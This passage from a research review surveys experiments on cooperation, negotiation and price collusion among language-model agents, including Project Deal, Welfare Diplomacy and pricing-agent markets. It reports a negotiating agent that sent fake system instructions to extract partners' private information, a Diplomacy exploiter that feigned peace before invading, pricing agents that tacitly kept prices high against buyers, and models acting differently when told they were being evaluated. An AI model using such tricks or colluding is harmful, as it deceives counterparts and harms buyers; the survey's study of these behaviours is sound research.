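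*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with 41 open-weight models. Across six games, versions with a thinking mode were not reliably further from the efficient outcome than versions without one. So reasoning made some models from 2024 and early 2025 less cooperative, but this does not hold for all models.

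Affonso's results for the last of ten rounds help distinguish strategic from non-strategic cooperation. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time in each of the first nine rounds but never in the tenth, when nobody could punish it for defecting. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth. In a long business relationship, the two models would look similar until one side knew the relationship was about to end. However, Affonso notes that Claude may not have reasoned backwards from the last round.

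### Free-riders and wasted contributions in groups

Experiments with larger groups go back to GovSim, a simulation that Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. In one scenario, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Whatever they leave doubles each month, so together they can take up to 50 tons a month from a full lake without shrinking the stock. GPT-4o did best of the 15 models tested but preserved the shared resource for all 12 months in only 53% of runs. Communication reduced overuse by 21%, and groups lasted longer when prompts asked agents to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. When a newcomer told to care only about its own profit joined four established GPT-4o agents, the survival rate fell to 33%.

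Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, gave eight newer models the power to write laws for the lake as computer code. When fish were plentiful, the share of groups that survived without anyone starving rose from 52.5% without laws to 75% with them, but the increase was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. When the lake could no longer feed all five agents, the share was 0% without laws and 2.5% with them. Agents often proposed exiling a member to save the others, but the rest usually voted against it.

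Exile sacrifices one agent so that the others can survive, so it is a Pareto improvement only if the exiled agent would have done no better by staying. By contrast, when Rehm gave groups a reserve of 100 units to redistribute as compensation, 27.5% of the groups survived without starvation, and nearly all of these kept all five members.

In *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (October 2026) measured how much a few persistent defectors could damage a larger group. They placed five agents instructed always to defect among 104 agents playing five rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma in pairs. Cooperation fell from 95.4% to 83.0% when the agents used GPT-5.5 and from 77.9% to 65.4% when they used GLM-4.7. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the average payoff fell by more than 30%.

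Part of this decline occurs because the averages include the defectors. If all agents played equally often and the other 99 had behaved as before, cooperation with GPT-5.5 would have fallen to about 90.8%. The remaining drop of almost 8 percentage points implies that the others also cooperated less. The averages don't show whether they only protected themselves against known defectors or also began to defect against cooperators, which would spread the damage beyond games with the original five.

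Another October study, *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), found agents that cooperated when it helped nobody. Six players started with 40 units each, and in each of ten rounds they could contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a shared pool. If the pool fell short of 120 units, everyone lost their remaining savings with probability p. If each player contributes an equal share of the target, 20 units, each keeps 20 for certain. If nobody contributes, each keeps 40(1 − p) on average, so the group does best to fill the pool if p is above 1/2 and to contribute nothing if p is below 1/2.

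Four of the five models contributed about 20 units at every positive level of risk. At a risk of 10%, this left them with a certain 20 units, when contributing nothing would have left them with 36 on average. A player who strongly disliked risk might make that trade, but four of the five models also contributed when the risk was zero, which left every player worse off than if nobody had contributed and each had kept all 40 units.

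The instructions accounted for some of this behaviour. When Huynh and colleagues told agents that only their own final payoff mattered, Claude Haiku 4.5's contribution fell from 20.9 units to 0.3 at zero risk, but the model still contributed 19.8 units at 10% risk. When asked separately, several models correctly identified which strategy had the higher payoff at each level of risk, yet they hardly changed their contributions.

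When agents contributed exactly their share, the group missed its target if any one of them gave less. Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached the target, but when Qwen3-235B replaced one of them, the group reached it in only 11 of 30 games. Qwen usually contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last, which left the pool 2 units short.

Selection also supported cooperation less reliably than in CoopEval. Within a group, the player that contributes least earns most, so when the population was a single group of six, selection favoured Qwen. At a risk of 90%, the models it favoured reached the target in 47% of games, against 76% for models chosen at random. In a population of 30 agents that formed random groups, selection instead favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk. CoopEval's near-perfect scores may therefore not hold for agents that compete mainly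 with their immediate partners.

### How much such games can establish

In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Cecilia Elena Tilli argues that cooperation in games like these is weak evidence of how advanced agents will behave in the real world. The games are very simple, and adding complexity makes it harder to separate cooperativeness from general reasoning ability. Models also respond to details of wording unrelated to the incentives. Their training data probably includes the classic games, and they may have learned answers that don't apply to less familiar situations.

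Tilli also doubts that current models pursue goals well enough for their choices to reveal strategic intentions. An agent might cooperate only because it has failed to notice that it would gain more by defecting, and a later model might notice. Finally, models may recognize that they are in a test and behave differently. Perrault and Wilder's experiments, described earlier, support this concern, since two models became less cooperative when told they were in an evaluation.

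The newer experiments confirm several of these problems. Rehm asked models to vote on a law that would remove them from the group, and one sentence of framing raised their approval rate from 2.5% to 91%. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99% of the time in one dilemma when it saw one past round, but 25% of the time when it saw 80. Gemma-3-12B cooperated almost always. Tewolde and colleagues found that their models did best in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which they suspect may be due to its simplicity or its prominence in training data. They also saw GPT-4o identify the best action and then choose at random to "stay unpredictable".

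Tilli's alternative is to measure separate properties of agents instead of judging whole scenarios as cooperative or not. Researchers would study how each property affects the outcomes of interactions, and separately test how far a given agent has it. Her list has five groups:

| Group | Properties |
|---|---|
| Basic motivations | Whose interests or values the agent serves, altruism, spite or a wish to be ahead, impartiality between partners, patience |
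| Modelling itself and others | Understanding others' minds, judging their trustworthiness, self-awareness, assumptions about unknown agents |
| Communication and commitment | Ability to share or protect information, credibility, keeping commitments, persuasion, coercion, deception |
| Norms | Concern for reputation, understanding norms, following them, sanctioning violators, proposing institutions |
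| Strategy | Pursuit of goals, consistency, rationality, finding equilibria, seeking Pareto improvements, judging coalitions, resistance to exploitation |

The list includes properties that may do harm, and Tilli does not claim that more of any one property is always better. She also acknowledges that results could become obsolete if researchers define a property badly or overlook an important one. Simulated dilemmas would still be useful for checking whether agents with known properties interact as researchers predicted.

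*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) shows why it is useful to measure capability and cooperation separately. Ten copies of a model had to complete tasks using information that other copies held. Sharing was free, and every agent was told to maximize the group's revenue. Groups of OpenAI's o3 achieved only 17% of the best possible result, while groups of the weaker o3-mini achieved 50%. When software answered all requests automatically, the o3 groups reached 95%, so o3 was capable of doing the tasks. When software made the requests and o3 answered them, the groups reached only 15%. A small payment for sharing improved the results of models that had withheld information.

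Even this separation was imperfect. With automatic requests, o3-mini's score fell from 50% to 17%, although receiving all the right requests should have made it easier to help others. The automation must have affected its behaviour in some way beyond removing the need to ask.

Tilli's criticism applies most strongly to specific rates of cooperation. These depend on the model's version, the stated goal and the length of the history, so a figure such as 71.5% indicates little about how the same model would behave in a real market. Comparisons that keep the models and games the same while changing the rules are more reliable, because a general bias towards cooperating or defecting affects every condition. Familiarity from training data also can't easily explain CoopEval's ranking, because repetition, the best-known way to sustain cooperation, scored below mediators and contracts.

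Failures in easy settings are also more informative than successes. If models can't use reputation in a simple game where full cooperation is theoretically possible, it would be risky to assume they can use it among strangers in a complicated market. The near-perfect scores under contracts are weaker evidence about real markets, where agents must discover the payoffs themselves and someone has to enforce the terms.

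Kumar and colleagues tested whether behaviour in games predicts behaviour elsewhere by having teams of agents analyse data and write scientific reports on a shared budget. Models that had taken more from a common pool in one game produced worse reports by every measure. Models that had put more effort into a coordination game wrote reports that were more accurate but less complete and of lower quality. The game results therefore gave some information about teamwork, but not a simple ranking of models from less to more cooperative.

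A model's cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma may be even less useful for predicting how it bargains. Affonso found that models that cooperated more in that game did not generally demand less when dividing a sum with another model.

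## Experiments with AI agents that negotiate

Cooperating in a social dilemma is different from reaching a good bargain, so researchers also test negotiation directly. To show that more cooperative agents avoid bargaining failure, experimenters must know what each outcome is worth to each side. Otherwise, they can't tell how far a deal falls short of the Pareto frontier. They must also vary how cooperative the agents are while keeping everything else the same. If the more cooperative agents also run on a better model or have more careful instructions, those differences could explain their success.

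Experimenters then need to measure three things: how often the agents agree, what share of the possible joint gains they realise, and how they divide those gains. In Nash's barter example, if Bill and Jack swap only the book for the pen, they reach an agreement but realise 11 of a possible 18 in joint gains, or 61%, and Bill gets 8 of the 11.

When agents bargain only over a price, they lose value only by failing to make deals that would benefit both sides. When they bargain over several issues, they can agree every time and still lose a lot of value. Suppose a tenant cares mostly about the rent and a landlord mostly about the length of the lease. If they split the difference on both, each does worse than if the tenant got a low rent and the landlord a long lease. How the agents divide the gains also matters, because an agent can secure agreements by giving away its principal's share.

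### Warm agents and dominant agents

For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues ran a competition in which people wrote instructions for negotiating agents. In the preliminary round, 254 agents haggled over a used table. In the final, 197 agents negotiated the price of a chair, an employment contract and a rental contract, and each agent faced every other agent in both roles. The two rounds included 180,098 negotiations. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, so the differences between them came from their instructions.

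The agents reached a deal in 75% of the negotiations over the table, 68% over the chair, 69% over employment and 63% over rent. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 rated each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (assertive pursuit of one's own interests). One of the researchers independently rated a fifth of the instructions and mostly agreed with its ratings.

Vaccaro and colleagues found that warmer agents reached more deals. Counting failed negotiations, these agents also earned more for themselves and created more joint value. Among negotiations that ended in a deal, however, warmer agents earned fewer points than colder ones, and warmth had no significant effect on joint value. Warmer agents therefore did well because they reached agreement more often, not because they found better contracts. Dominant agents got more out of the deals they made, but their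 negotiations ran longer, and long negotiations were more likely to fail.

An agent can concede more in each deal and still score higher on average if it reaches agreement more often. In the employment negotiations, agents averaged 1,634 points, and each side got 500 points if they failed to agree. With an agreement rate of 69%, this implies that a deal was worth roughly 2,140 points to each side. An agent that raised its agreement rate to 79% could therefore accept about 200 points less in every deal and still have the same average.

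The competition shows only that warmth and success were correlated. Entrants chose their own wording, and those who wrote warm instructions may also have given their agents better advice on other matters. The overall winner, for example, told its agent to work out its goals, priorities and walk-away point before each negotiation.

An agent can also be warm without caring about the other side. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes a successful agent called "Therapist 2.0", whose instructions were to build rapport and then use what it learned to get as much value as possible. This agent was friendly but may have given no weight to its partner's payoff. Another agent, "The Art of the Deal", had instructions to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. Its partners often walked away, so it struggled to gain much even for itself.

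Another agent tricked its partners into revealing private information. It sent each partner a message disguised as a system instruction, which asked for three offers, from the partner's opening offer to its final one, and promised that the sender would not see the answer. A partner that answered honestly would have revealed how much it was willing to concede. The deceptive agent was among the best at claiming value, but its partners were among the least satisfied.

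Warmth was associated with success, but among the 157 people who took part in both rounds, agents became less warm and more dominant on average after their designers saw the preliminary results. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that competitive pressure may explain this. If so, users who compare their agents' results with other people's may not choose the agents that reach the most deals.

### Cooperation with unfamiliar partners

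A contest at NeurIPS 2024, a machine-learning conference, tested a broader form of cooperativeness. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. The contest used Concordia, a text-based simulator in which a "game master" program decides what happens when agents act. Twenty-five teams wrote agents without knowing which situations or partners the agents would face in the final evaluation.

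The scenarios included merchants haggling over fruit, friends choosing a pub, workers deciding whether to strike, and two villages negotiating an alliance against raiders. Copies of the tested agent were sometimes in the majority, while at other times the agent was a newcomer among partners with a different strategy, such as stubbornness or naive altruism.

On a scale from 0 to 1, the average agent scored 0.426. Only five agents did significantly better than a simple "rational agent" that the organisers used for comparison. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that required skills such as negotiation, persuasion or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The best agents differed from the comparison agent mainly in their persuasiveness.

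A language model rated the agents' fairness, empathy and other traits from records of their behaviour, and agents with higher ratings tended to score better. This is only a correlation, and the contest's design partly produced it, because the organisers built most of the scenarios so that an agent could do well only by finding opportunities for mutual gain. A single score also can't show whether an agent succeeded by enlarging the joint gains or by taking a larger share of them.

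All the agents used Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, and Smith and colleagues attribute many of the failures to the model's limitations. Several entrants said their agents had done much better in the practice scenarios. So the average of 0.426 is a poor guide to what current models can do.

Experiments that assign dispositions to agents come closer to testing cause and effect. *Investigating and Extending Homans' Social Exchange Theory* (2025) made agents either prosocial or selfish and let them exchange resources. Selfish agents more often delivered less than they had promised. Prosocial agents ended with resources worth 343.0 on average, compared with 300.3 for selfish agents, and the prosocial agents' results varied less.

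The experimenters assigned the agents' dispositions, so the result is evidence that prosociality itself raised the agents' average gains, by about 14%. On average, the prosocial agents did not lose out by being prosocial, although some selfish agents did very well. But the advantage came largely from keeping agreements, so the experiment is better evidence about commitment than about finding an efficient deal. We also can't tell from the averages how much of the possible gains the agents missed.

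*How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (2025) assigns seven personas, including cooperative, altruistic and selfish ones, to agents bargaining over a single price. This design can test whether a persona changes the price or the chance of a deal, but not whether it helps agents find better combinations of terms. The cooperative persona also combines a desire for both sides to gain, an effort to avoid conflict and a preference for empathy over persuasion, so if it reached more deals, any of these could be the reason.

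A model may also make concessions without being told to. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared people, agents based on GPT-4o, and programs that used probability theory to update their beliefs. The programs gained the most, and the GPT-4o agents gained about as much as people did. People tended to limit themselves to trades that seemed fair, while the GPT-4o agents made generous proposals that others were likely to accept. An agent that makes such proposals may look cooperative in a test but be easy to exploit in a market.

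### Trading for real people

Anthropic's Project Deal tested agents with real principals and real goods. In the version of the market whose trades people carried out, the agents listed more than 500 items and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. An unsold item might have been a missed opportunity or something nobody wanted, so these figures don't show how much of the possible gains the market realised. A completed deal could also be a mistake, as when one agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

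Anthropic varied the agents' capability rather than their cooperativeness. In two of the four versions of the experiment, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model, or by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each difference was about a fifth of the median price of $12.

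Random assignment makes it likely that the better model caused these differences. But a higher price only moves money from the buyer to the seller. The extra deals could have raised joint welfare, though some may have replaced deals that people with Haiku would otherwise have made.

The people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice the disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant a deal was fair to both sides, participants rated Haiku's deals 4.06 on average and Opus's 4.05. Of the 28 people who had a different model in each of the two mixed markets, 11 preferred the results they got with Haiku. A satisfaction survey would therefore be a poor way to measure how a negotiation divided the gains.

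In Project Deal, some participants asked their agents to be nice to colleagues, while others told them to bargain hard. Items sold by agents told to bargain hard went for about $6 more, but their owners had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After accounting for this, Anthropic found that aggressive instructions had no significant effect on prices or on the chance of a sale. Participants chose their own instructions, so this was not a controlled test of cooperativeness.

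Instructions seemed to matter much more in the competition than in Project Deal, perhaps partly because of how the competition was designed. Vaccaro and colleagues told each agent to pretend it had never learned anything about negotiation and to rely entirely on its designer's advice. Project Deal's agents could use what they already knew, so a sentence or two about haggling may have changed their behaviour less.

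In other simulations of consumer markets, weaker agents cost their users money. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more than buyers whose agents were as strong as the seller's. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses proposals to remedy this by giving everyone a basic agent or by using credentials that let an agent deal only with others of similar ability. Both proposals could make the gains less unequal without necessarily making negotiations more efficient.

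### Agreements that leave value behind

The clearest evidence that agents can reach agreement without reaching an efficient outcome comes from negotiations over several issues. In *Mind or Message?* (2026), 160 pairs of agents reached agreement 96.2% of the time, after about six turns on average. They exchanged package offers and made concessions much as competent negotiators would. But only 0.7% of the agreements were Pareto-efficient, and the average deal lost 20.5% of the available joint value.

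The agents even missed gains that required no concession. On one issue, both sides wanted the same outcome, but they reached it no more often than the study's baseline, which did so about a quarter of the time. Across all issues, the agents lost 3.7 percentage points less joint value than the baseline, so negotiating helped only slightly.

*Mind or Message?* compares the agents' mistake to the incompatibility bias, a tendency to assume that the other side wants the opposite of what one wants. It attributes the mistake to a failure to represent the other side's preferences rather than to competitive feeling. If that is right, making the agents friendlier might not correct it.

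*From Chats to Markets* (2026) tested newer models on 160 negotiation tasks and measured efficiency and fairness separately. A deal counted as efficient if the two sides together got nearly the maximum possible value. It also counted as fair if the product of their payoffs was high enough. On the Pareto frontier, this requires the worse-off side to get at least about 28% of the total.

| Model | Efficient deals | Efficient and fair deals |
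|---|---|---|
| Claude | 21.2% | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 14.5% | 8.1% |

Claude reached the Pareto frontier clearly more often than GPT-5.4, but about three in five of its efficient deals were lopsided, compared with a little under half of GPT-5.4's. As a result, the two models were almost equally likely to reach a deal that was both efficient and fair. The models differ in ability as well as disposition, so this comparison can't show what cooperativeness contributed.

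Agents can also lose part of the gains from a deal by haggling for too long. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) studies supply-chain bargaining with private information, where theory predicts that rational agents will agree within two rounds whenever both could gain from a deal. It measures the share of the possible gains that language-model agents realise, before and after subtracting losses from delay. The experimenters keep the prompts fixed to isolate the model's contribution, but this design can't separate a model's disposition from its ability either.

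As the title of *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) suggests, an agent can know more about its partner without reaching better deals. The study separately measures whether an agent has correctly identified its partner's priorities, whether its next offer uses that knowledge, and whether the offer also gains something on the agent's own priorities. Without the last measure, an agent that gives its partner everything the partner wants could pass for a skilled negotiator. That measure would also help tests of efficiency distinguish cooperative capability from generosity.

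Human negotiators also fall short of the Pareto frontier. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) used realistic cases from a business-school course and found that GPT-5 negotiated as well as trained students or better. A deal that misses the frontier by a single point counts as inefficient, so the average share of value lost is more informative than the percentage of deals that are exactly efficient.

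### Peace and exploitation in Welfare Diplomacy

An earlier benchmark tested cooperation among more than two parties. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players each command the armies and fleets of a European power before the First World War. They negotiate in private and compete for territories called supply centres, and the first to capture 18 wins. As in chess, one player can gain only if another loses, so the players as a group can't suffer a bargaining failure.

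*Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) changed the rules of the board game Diplomacy to make mutual gains possible. Each winter, a player receives welfare points equal to its supply centres minus its military units. The game ends after a fixed number of years, nobody wins outright, and each player tries to collect as many points as possible. All the players can therefore gain by disarming, but a disarmed country is easier to invade.

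Mukobi and colleagues analysed a simplified map on which each player has a home centre and an unclaimed centre next to it. They proved that, with six or more players, there are equilibria in which each player claims its neighbouring centre, disbands its units in an agreed year and joins in punishing anyone who attacks. Disarming earlier makes everyone better off but requires more cooperation, because an attacker has time to rebuild its forces and the others must be able to punish it together.

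Mukobi and colleagues created a bargaining problem by adding a player so that two neighbours shared an unclaimed supply centre. Either neighbour can get the centre in a Pareto-efficient equilibrium, and each prefers the equilibrium in which it does. The proof covers only this simplified map, but they conjecture that the full game has similar problems, for instance over how Austria, Russia, Turkey and Italy should divide the Balkans.

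In the experiments, seven copies of the same model played games lasting ten in-game years. To score each model, the researchers multiplied the players' average yearly points together and took the seventh root. This measure rewards equality as well as a high total, since the score is zero if even one player gets nothing. GPT-4 scored highest. Claude 2.0 also did better than random play, but many of the other models did not.

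Agents captured far fewer centres from one another under the new rules than under the original ones. As in CoopEval, changing the rules made similar agents less aggressive. But Mukobi and colleagues did not vary how cooperative a given model was, and GPT-4 may have scored well because it understood the game better.

Mukobi and colleagues then tested whether peaceful agents could protect themselves. Their "exploiter" played like GPT-4 until three years had passed or the other players had no more than ten units between them. It then switched to a program trained to conquer territory in ordinary Diplomacy. It disarmed and collected its points once it had captured more than ten centres or only two years remained.

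A single exploiter could gain at the other agents' expense. When there were two, each gained less because they had to share the conquered territory. The peaceful agents often disarmed beside openly aggressive neighbours, failed to coordinate a defence, and kept assuming good intentions long after an attack had begun. The more cooperative side clearly did worse in these games, which testing the models only against copies of themselves would not have shown. However, each group of exploiters played only one game against each model, so the size of their gains is uncertain.

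The models in these experiments date from 2023, and their scores no longer indicate what AI agents can do. The 2026 studies of GPT-5.4 and its contemporaries better indicate how well agents can find efficient deals. But in those studies, two sides bargain over terms and neither can invade the other, so the results don't show whether newer models would still disarm beside an aggressive neighbour.

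## Who is left out: collusion, coercion and people outside the agreement

In most of the negotiations described so far, everyone with a stake in the deal had an agent taking part in it. Markets are different, because an agreement among sellers also affects their customers. Suppose that two sellers offer the same good, which costs them nothing to produce, and that buyers purchase Q = 100 − P units at a price of P. If the sellers compete, they undercut each other until the price reaches 0. If they stop competing, the best they can do together is to charge 50 and sell 50 units:

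| | Price of 0 | Price of 50 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers' profit | 0 | 2,500 | +2,500 |
| Buyers' gain | 5,000 | 1,250 | −3,750 |
| Total | 5,000 | 3,750 | −1,250 |

The buyers' gain is what the goods are worth to them minus what they pay. The missing 1,250 is the value of the 50 units that people would take at a price of 0 but not at 50.

For the sellers, a price war is a bargaining failure, because both would rather charge 50. They also face a Prisoner's Dilemma. At a price of 50 each earns 1,250, but a seller who cut the price to 49 would take every customer and earn 2,499. Agents that did not undercut each other would put their principals on the Pareto frontier, if only the sellers count.

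If the buyers count too, whether the price of 50 is Pareto-efficient depends on what is feasible. Suppose the buyers could jointly pay the sellers 3,000 to charge nothing. The sellers would then gain 500 and the buyers 750, so the price of 50 is inefficient. But if no such payment is possible and every buyer must pay the same price, a price cut would hurt the sellers, so 50 is Pareto-efficient even for society as a whole. The only objection to it is then that joint welfare would be higher at a lower price. A price of 60 is worse for everyone than 50, because the sellers earn 2,400 and the buyers gain only 800.

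### The case for broad cooperative competence

Dafoe and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that better cooperation can harm people outside the cooperating group. For example, reputation systems on hidden websites help criminals trust one another, and a more united country can endanger its rivals. Dafoe and colleagues still proposed as a baseline that "large and broadly distributed increases in cooperative competence" tend to improve welfare overall.

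They gave two theoretical arguments for this hypothesis, and a historical one about the success of larger cooperative groups. The first is that cooperation by definition benefits the people who cooperate, while harm to outsiders is only a second-order effect, so if many people become better at cooperating, the direct gains should often outweigh that harm. The second is that gains in cooperative skill add up, unlike gains in coercive skill, which tend to cancel out.

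The cartel shows a weakness in the argument about direct gains, because an indirect effect can be larger than a direct one. The sellers gain 2,500 and the buyers lose 3,750. Buyers would lose more than sellers gain with other numbers too. When sellers raise a price above cost, they gain exactly what the remaining customers lose, but nobody gains the benefit lost by customers who stop buying.

Much therefore depends on the words "broadly distributed". Suppose the buyers also learn to act together and buy only on jointly agreed terms. The two sides are then bargaining over 5,000, and neither gets anything without a deal. If they split it evenly, each side gets 2,500. Joint welfare is back at its competitive level, as the hypothesis predicts, but the buyers have only half what they had when nobody was good at cooperating.

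Buyers may also be slower to acquire the skill. Two sellers with 1,250 each at stake can organise more easily than thousands of customers who each lose a little. AI agents could make organising easier, but only for customers who have one. Dafoe and colleagues said that the strength of their argument depends on the social context, and left open when it holds.

### What pricing agents do to buyers

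Economists studied this problem before language models set prices. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment by Calvano and colleagues in which two copies of a simple learning algorithm set prices in a simulated market. The algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. They punished price cuts and then returned to the high price, much as a tit-for-tat trader punishes cheating and then forgives it.

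Lee also cites some evidence from real markets, a 2024 study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues. Where two stations competed locally, margins rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. In this case, wider adoption among sellers hurt buyers. A gain in competence can therefore spread widely among sellers without reaching the people who need protection from them.

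Fish and colleagues later tested language models in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), they call their work the first experimental study of autonomous collusion by such agents. They told GPT-4 agents to maximize long-run profit and said nothing about coordination, but the agents soon charged more than the competitive price. The agents' written plans mentioned a wish to avoid price wars, and small changes in the prompt affected how high prices rose.

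*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied one feature of the sellers at a time to find out what sustains high prices. The sellers were agents running on the open model DeepSeek-R1. A "patient" agent was instructed to maximize profit over a long period, while a "myopic" one considered only the present.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
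| Two myopic agents | About 0% |
| One patient and one myopic agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less market data | 7% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Patience makes cooperation easier to sustain in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and in this experiment it also raised prices. An agent patient enough to be a reliable long-term partner may therefore also be a reliable member of a cartel. Because the experimenters assigned the agents' patience, the result is better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of different models.

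Unequal sellers were usually, but not always, less successful at keeping prices high. When Keppo and colleagues paired a larger model with a smaller one, prices still rose by 21%, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed.

Lee tested markets with four sellers, using the cheapest models from four providers: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek's Flash model. The agents could see past prices but could not communicate. On both scales below, 0% and 100% mark the results of full competition and a perfect cartel, but in opposite order:

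| Models setting the four prices | Sellers' share of the possible cartel gains | Buyers' position (0% = cartel, 100% = competition) |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 21% |
| Four Gemini | 72% | −19% |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 76% |
| Four GPT | −15% | −11% |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | −1% |
| One of each | 2% | 94% |

In the all-GPT market, prices usually drifted so high that customers left, as in the example with a price of 60. Sellers earned less than they would have by competing, and buyers were worse off than under a perfect cartel. Someone who saw only the low profits might take them as a sign of fierce competition, so a study needs to measure outcomes for both buyers and sellers.

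The successful sellers may not have been cooperating deliberately. Every Claude agent opened at a price of 2.50 and every Gemini agent at 3.00, above the cartel price of about 2.05. They lowered their prices during the first 30 or so periods and then mostly stopped changing them. After that, when a rival had just undercut them, Gemini agents cut their own prices only 22% of the time and Claude agents only 18%. Lee found "cooperate" or "coordinate" in about half of these models' notes, but cautions that stated reasons may not be the real ones. Inertia might explain much of the result, although buyers pay as much as they would under a conspiracy.

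The gains also went to the agents that followed price increases rather than those that led them. In markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek agents, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. This small difference shifted about a quarter of the possible cartel gains from Gemini to DeepSeek. A regulator looking for the seller that profited most could therefore find one that had only followed another seller's price increases.

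How a company deploys a model can matter as much as which model it chooses. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied markets where the cheapest seller gets every customer, so theory predicts prices near cost. Agents that set a price every period after seeing the full history of both sellers' prices kept prices high. Agents that updated their pricing only every 25 or 50 periods, using a summary of past results, moved towards the competitive price.

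In further tests, hiding the rival's price and replacing the full history with a summary changed prices the most. With full histories and visible prices, 96–99% of the agents' notes discussed the rival, for example how to avoid a price war, compared with 3–6% with summaries and hidden prices. The size of each effect is uncertain because there were five runs per condition, but the results suggest that a seller's agent needs to observe its rival to cooperate with it. That is a reason to give agents less information in this market, although it would be a reason to give them more in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

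Sellers can also exploit buyers without agreeing on a price. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes language-model firms that divided a market by specialising in different products, without communicating. It also describes "vertical" collusion, in which platforms and sellers separately learn to exploit the biases of customers' shopping agents. A shopping agent would protect its buyer poorly in that case, because its own biases are being exploited.

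### Bidders who learn to bid low

Buyers can collude too. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, April 2026), agents bid for shares of a fixed resource, such as network capacity. Each agent pays its bid and receives a share proportional to it.

Suppose two bidders each value the whole resource at 2. In the Nash equilibrium, each bids 0.5, receives half the resource and gains 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If both bid 0.1 instead, each still receives half but gains 0.9. Over repeated ten-round games, agents based on Gemini Pro lowered their bids and came close to the Pareto frontier of their own payoffs.

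Yao and colleagues say this result maximizes social welfare, but their measure counts only the bidders. In the example, the two bidders together gain 0.8 and the operator's revenue falls from 1 to 0.2. The operator loses exactly what the bidders gain, so the outcome is no more efficient. If the operator needs that revenue to maintain the network, everyone could eventually be worse off.

The study is also weak evidence that agents would do this unprompted. The prompt explained that lower bids would benefit both agents, made low bids the goal and told each agent to punish a partner that bid high. Agents told only to maximize their total gain over several rounds changed their behaviour slowly. Groups of more than two agents approached the frontier if they could see one another's bids, but not if they saw only the total.

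Now suppose the two bidders are countries that divide a disputed resource in proportion to their spending on weapons. The numbers are the same, but the spending is wasted instead of going to an operator. A treaty that cut each country's spending from 0.5 to 0.1 would save 0.8 in total and harm no one, as long as nobody else relied on the spending. An evaluator who saw only the bids and payoffs couldn't tell the treaty from the collusion.

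### Whether gains in coercive skill cancel out

In their other argument, Dafoe and colleagues compare coercion to chess, where two players who train equally hard remain evenly matched. The gains also cancel out in the weapons example if new technology makes each unit of spending twice as effective for both countries. Their shares stay the same, and neither has a reason to spend more.

But suppose that better technology makes small advantages more decisive, so that each country's share is proportional to the square of its spending. Each country still gets half the resource, but in equilibrium it now spends 1 instead of 0.5. Together they spend as much as the resource is worth, so neither keeps any of the gain it would otherwise have made. Equal improvements in coercion can therefore leave both sides worse off, even though neither gains an advantage.

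Dafoe and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They consider their argument strongest when coercion only transfers wealth and destroys nothing. For destructive abilities they appeal to deterrence, pointing out that states with nuclear weapons have been more careful with each other. But deterrence protects those who can retaliate, and a person without a capable agent, or a small company facing a large one, may be unable to. And if only one side becomes better at making threats, as in the earlier example of a $40 demand, no opposing gain cancels the improvement.

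Coercion and cooperation are also hard to separate because each can depend on the other. Dafoe and colleagues note that a legal contract helps two parties trust each other by exposing both to punishment for breaking it. They add that competition between groups has probably been a major source of cooperative skill, so training AI agents through such competition might also teach them to coerce. Pricing algorithms present the same difficulty, because the punishment that deters a trader from cheating also deters a seller from cutting prices.

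Dafoe and colleagues also argue that cooperative skill spreads because agents benefit from helping others become better cooperators. This is true when the others are future partners, but buyers have no such interest in helping sellers cooperate with one another, and a country may not want its rivals to form a stronger alliance.

### When agents cooperate at their principals' expense

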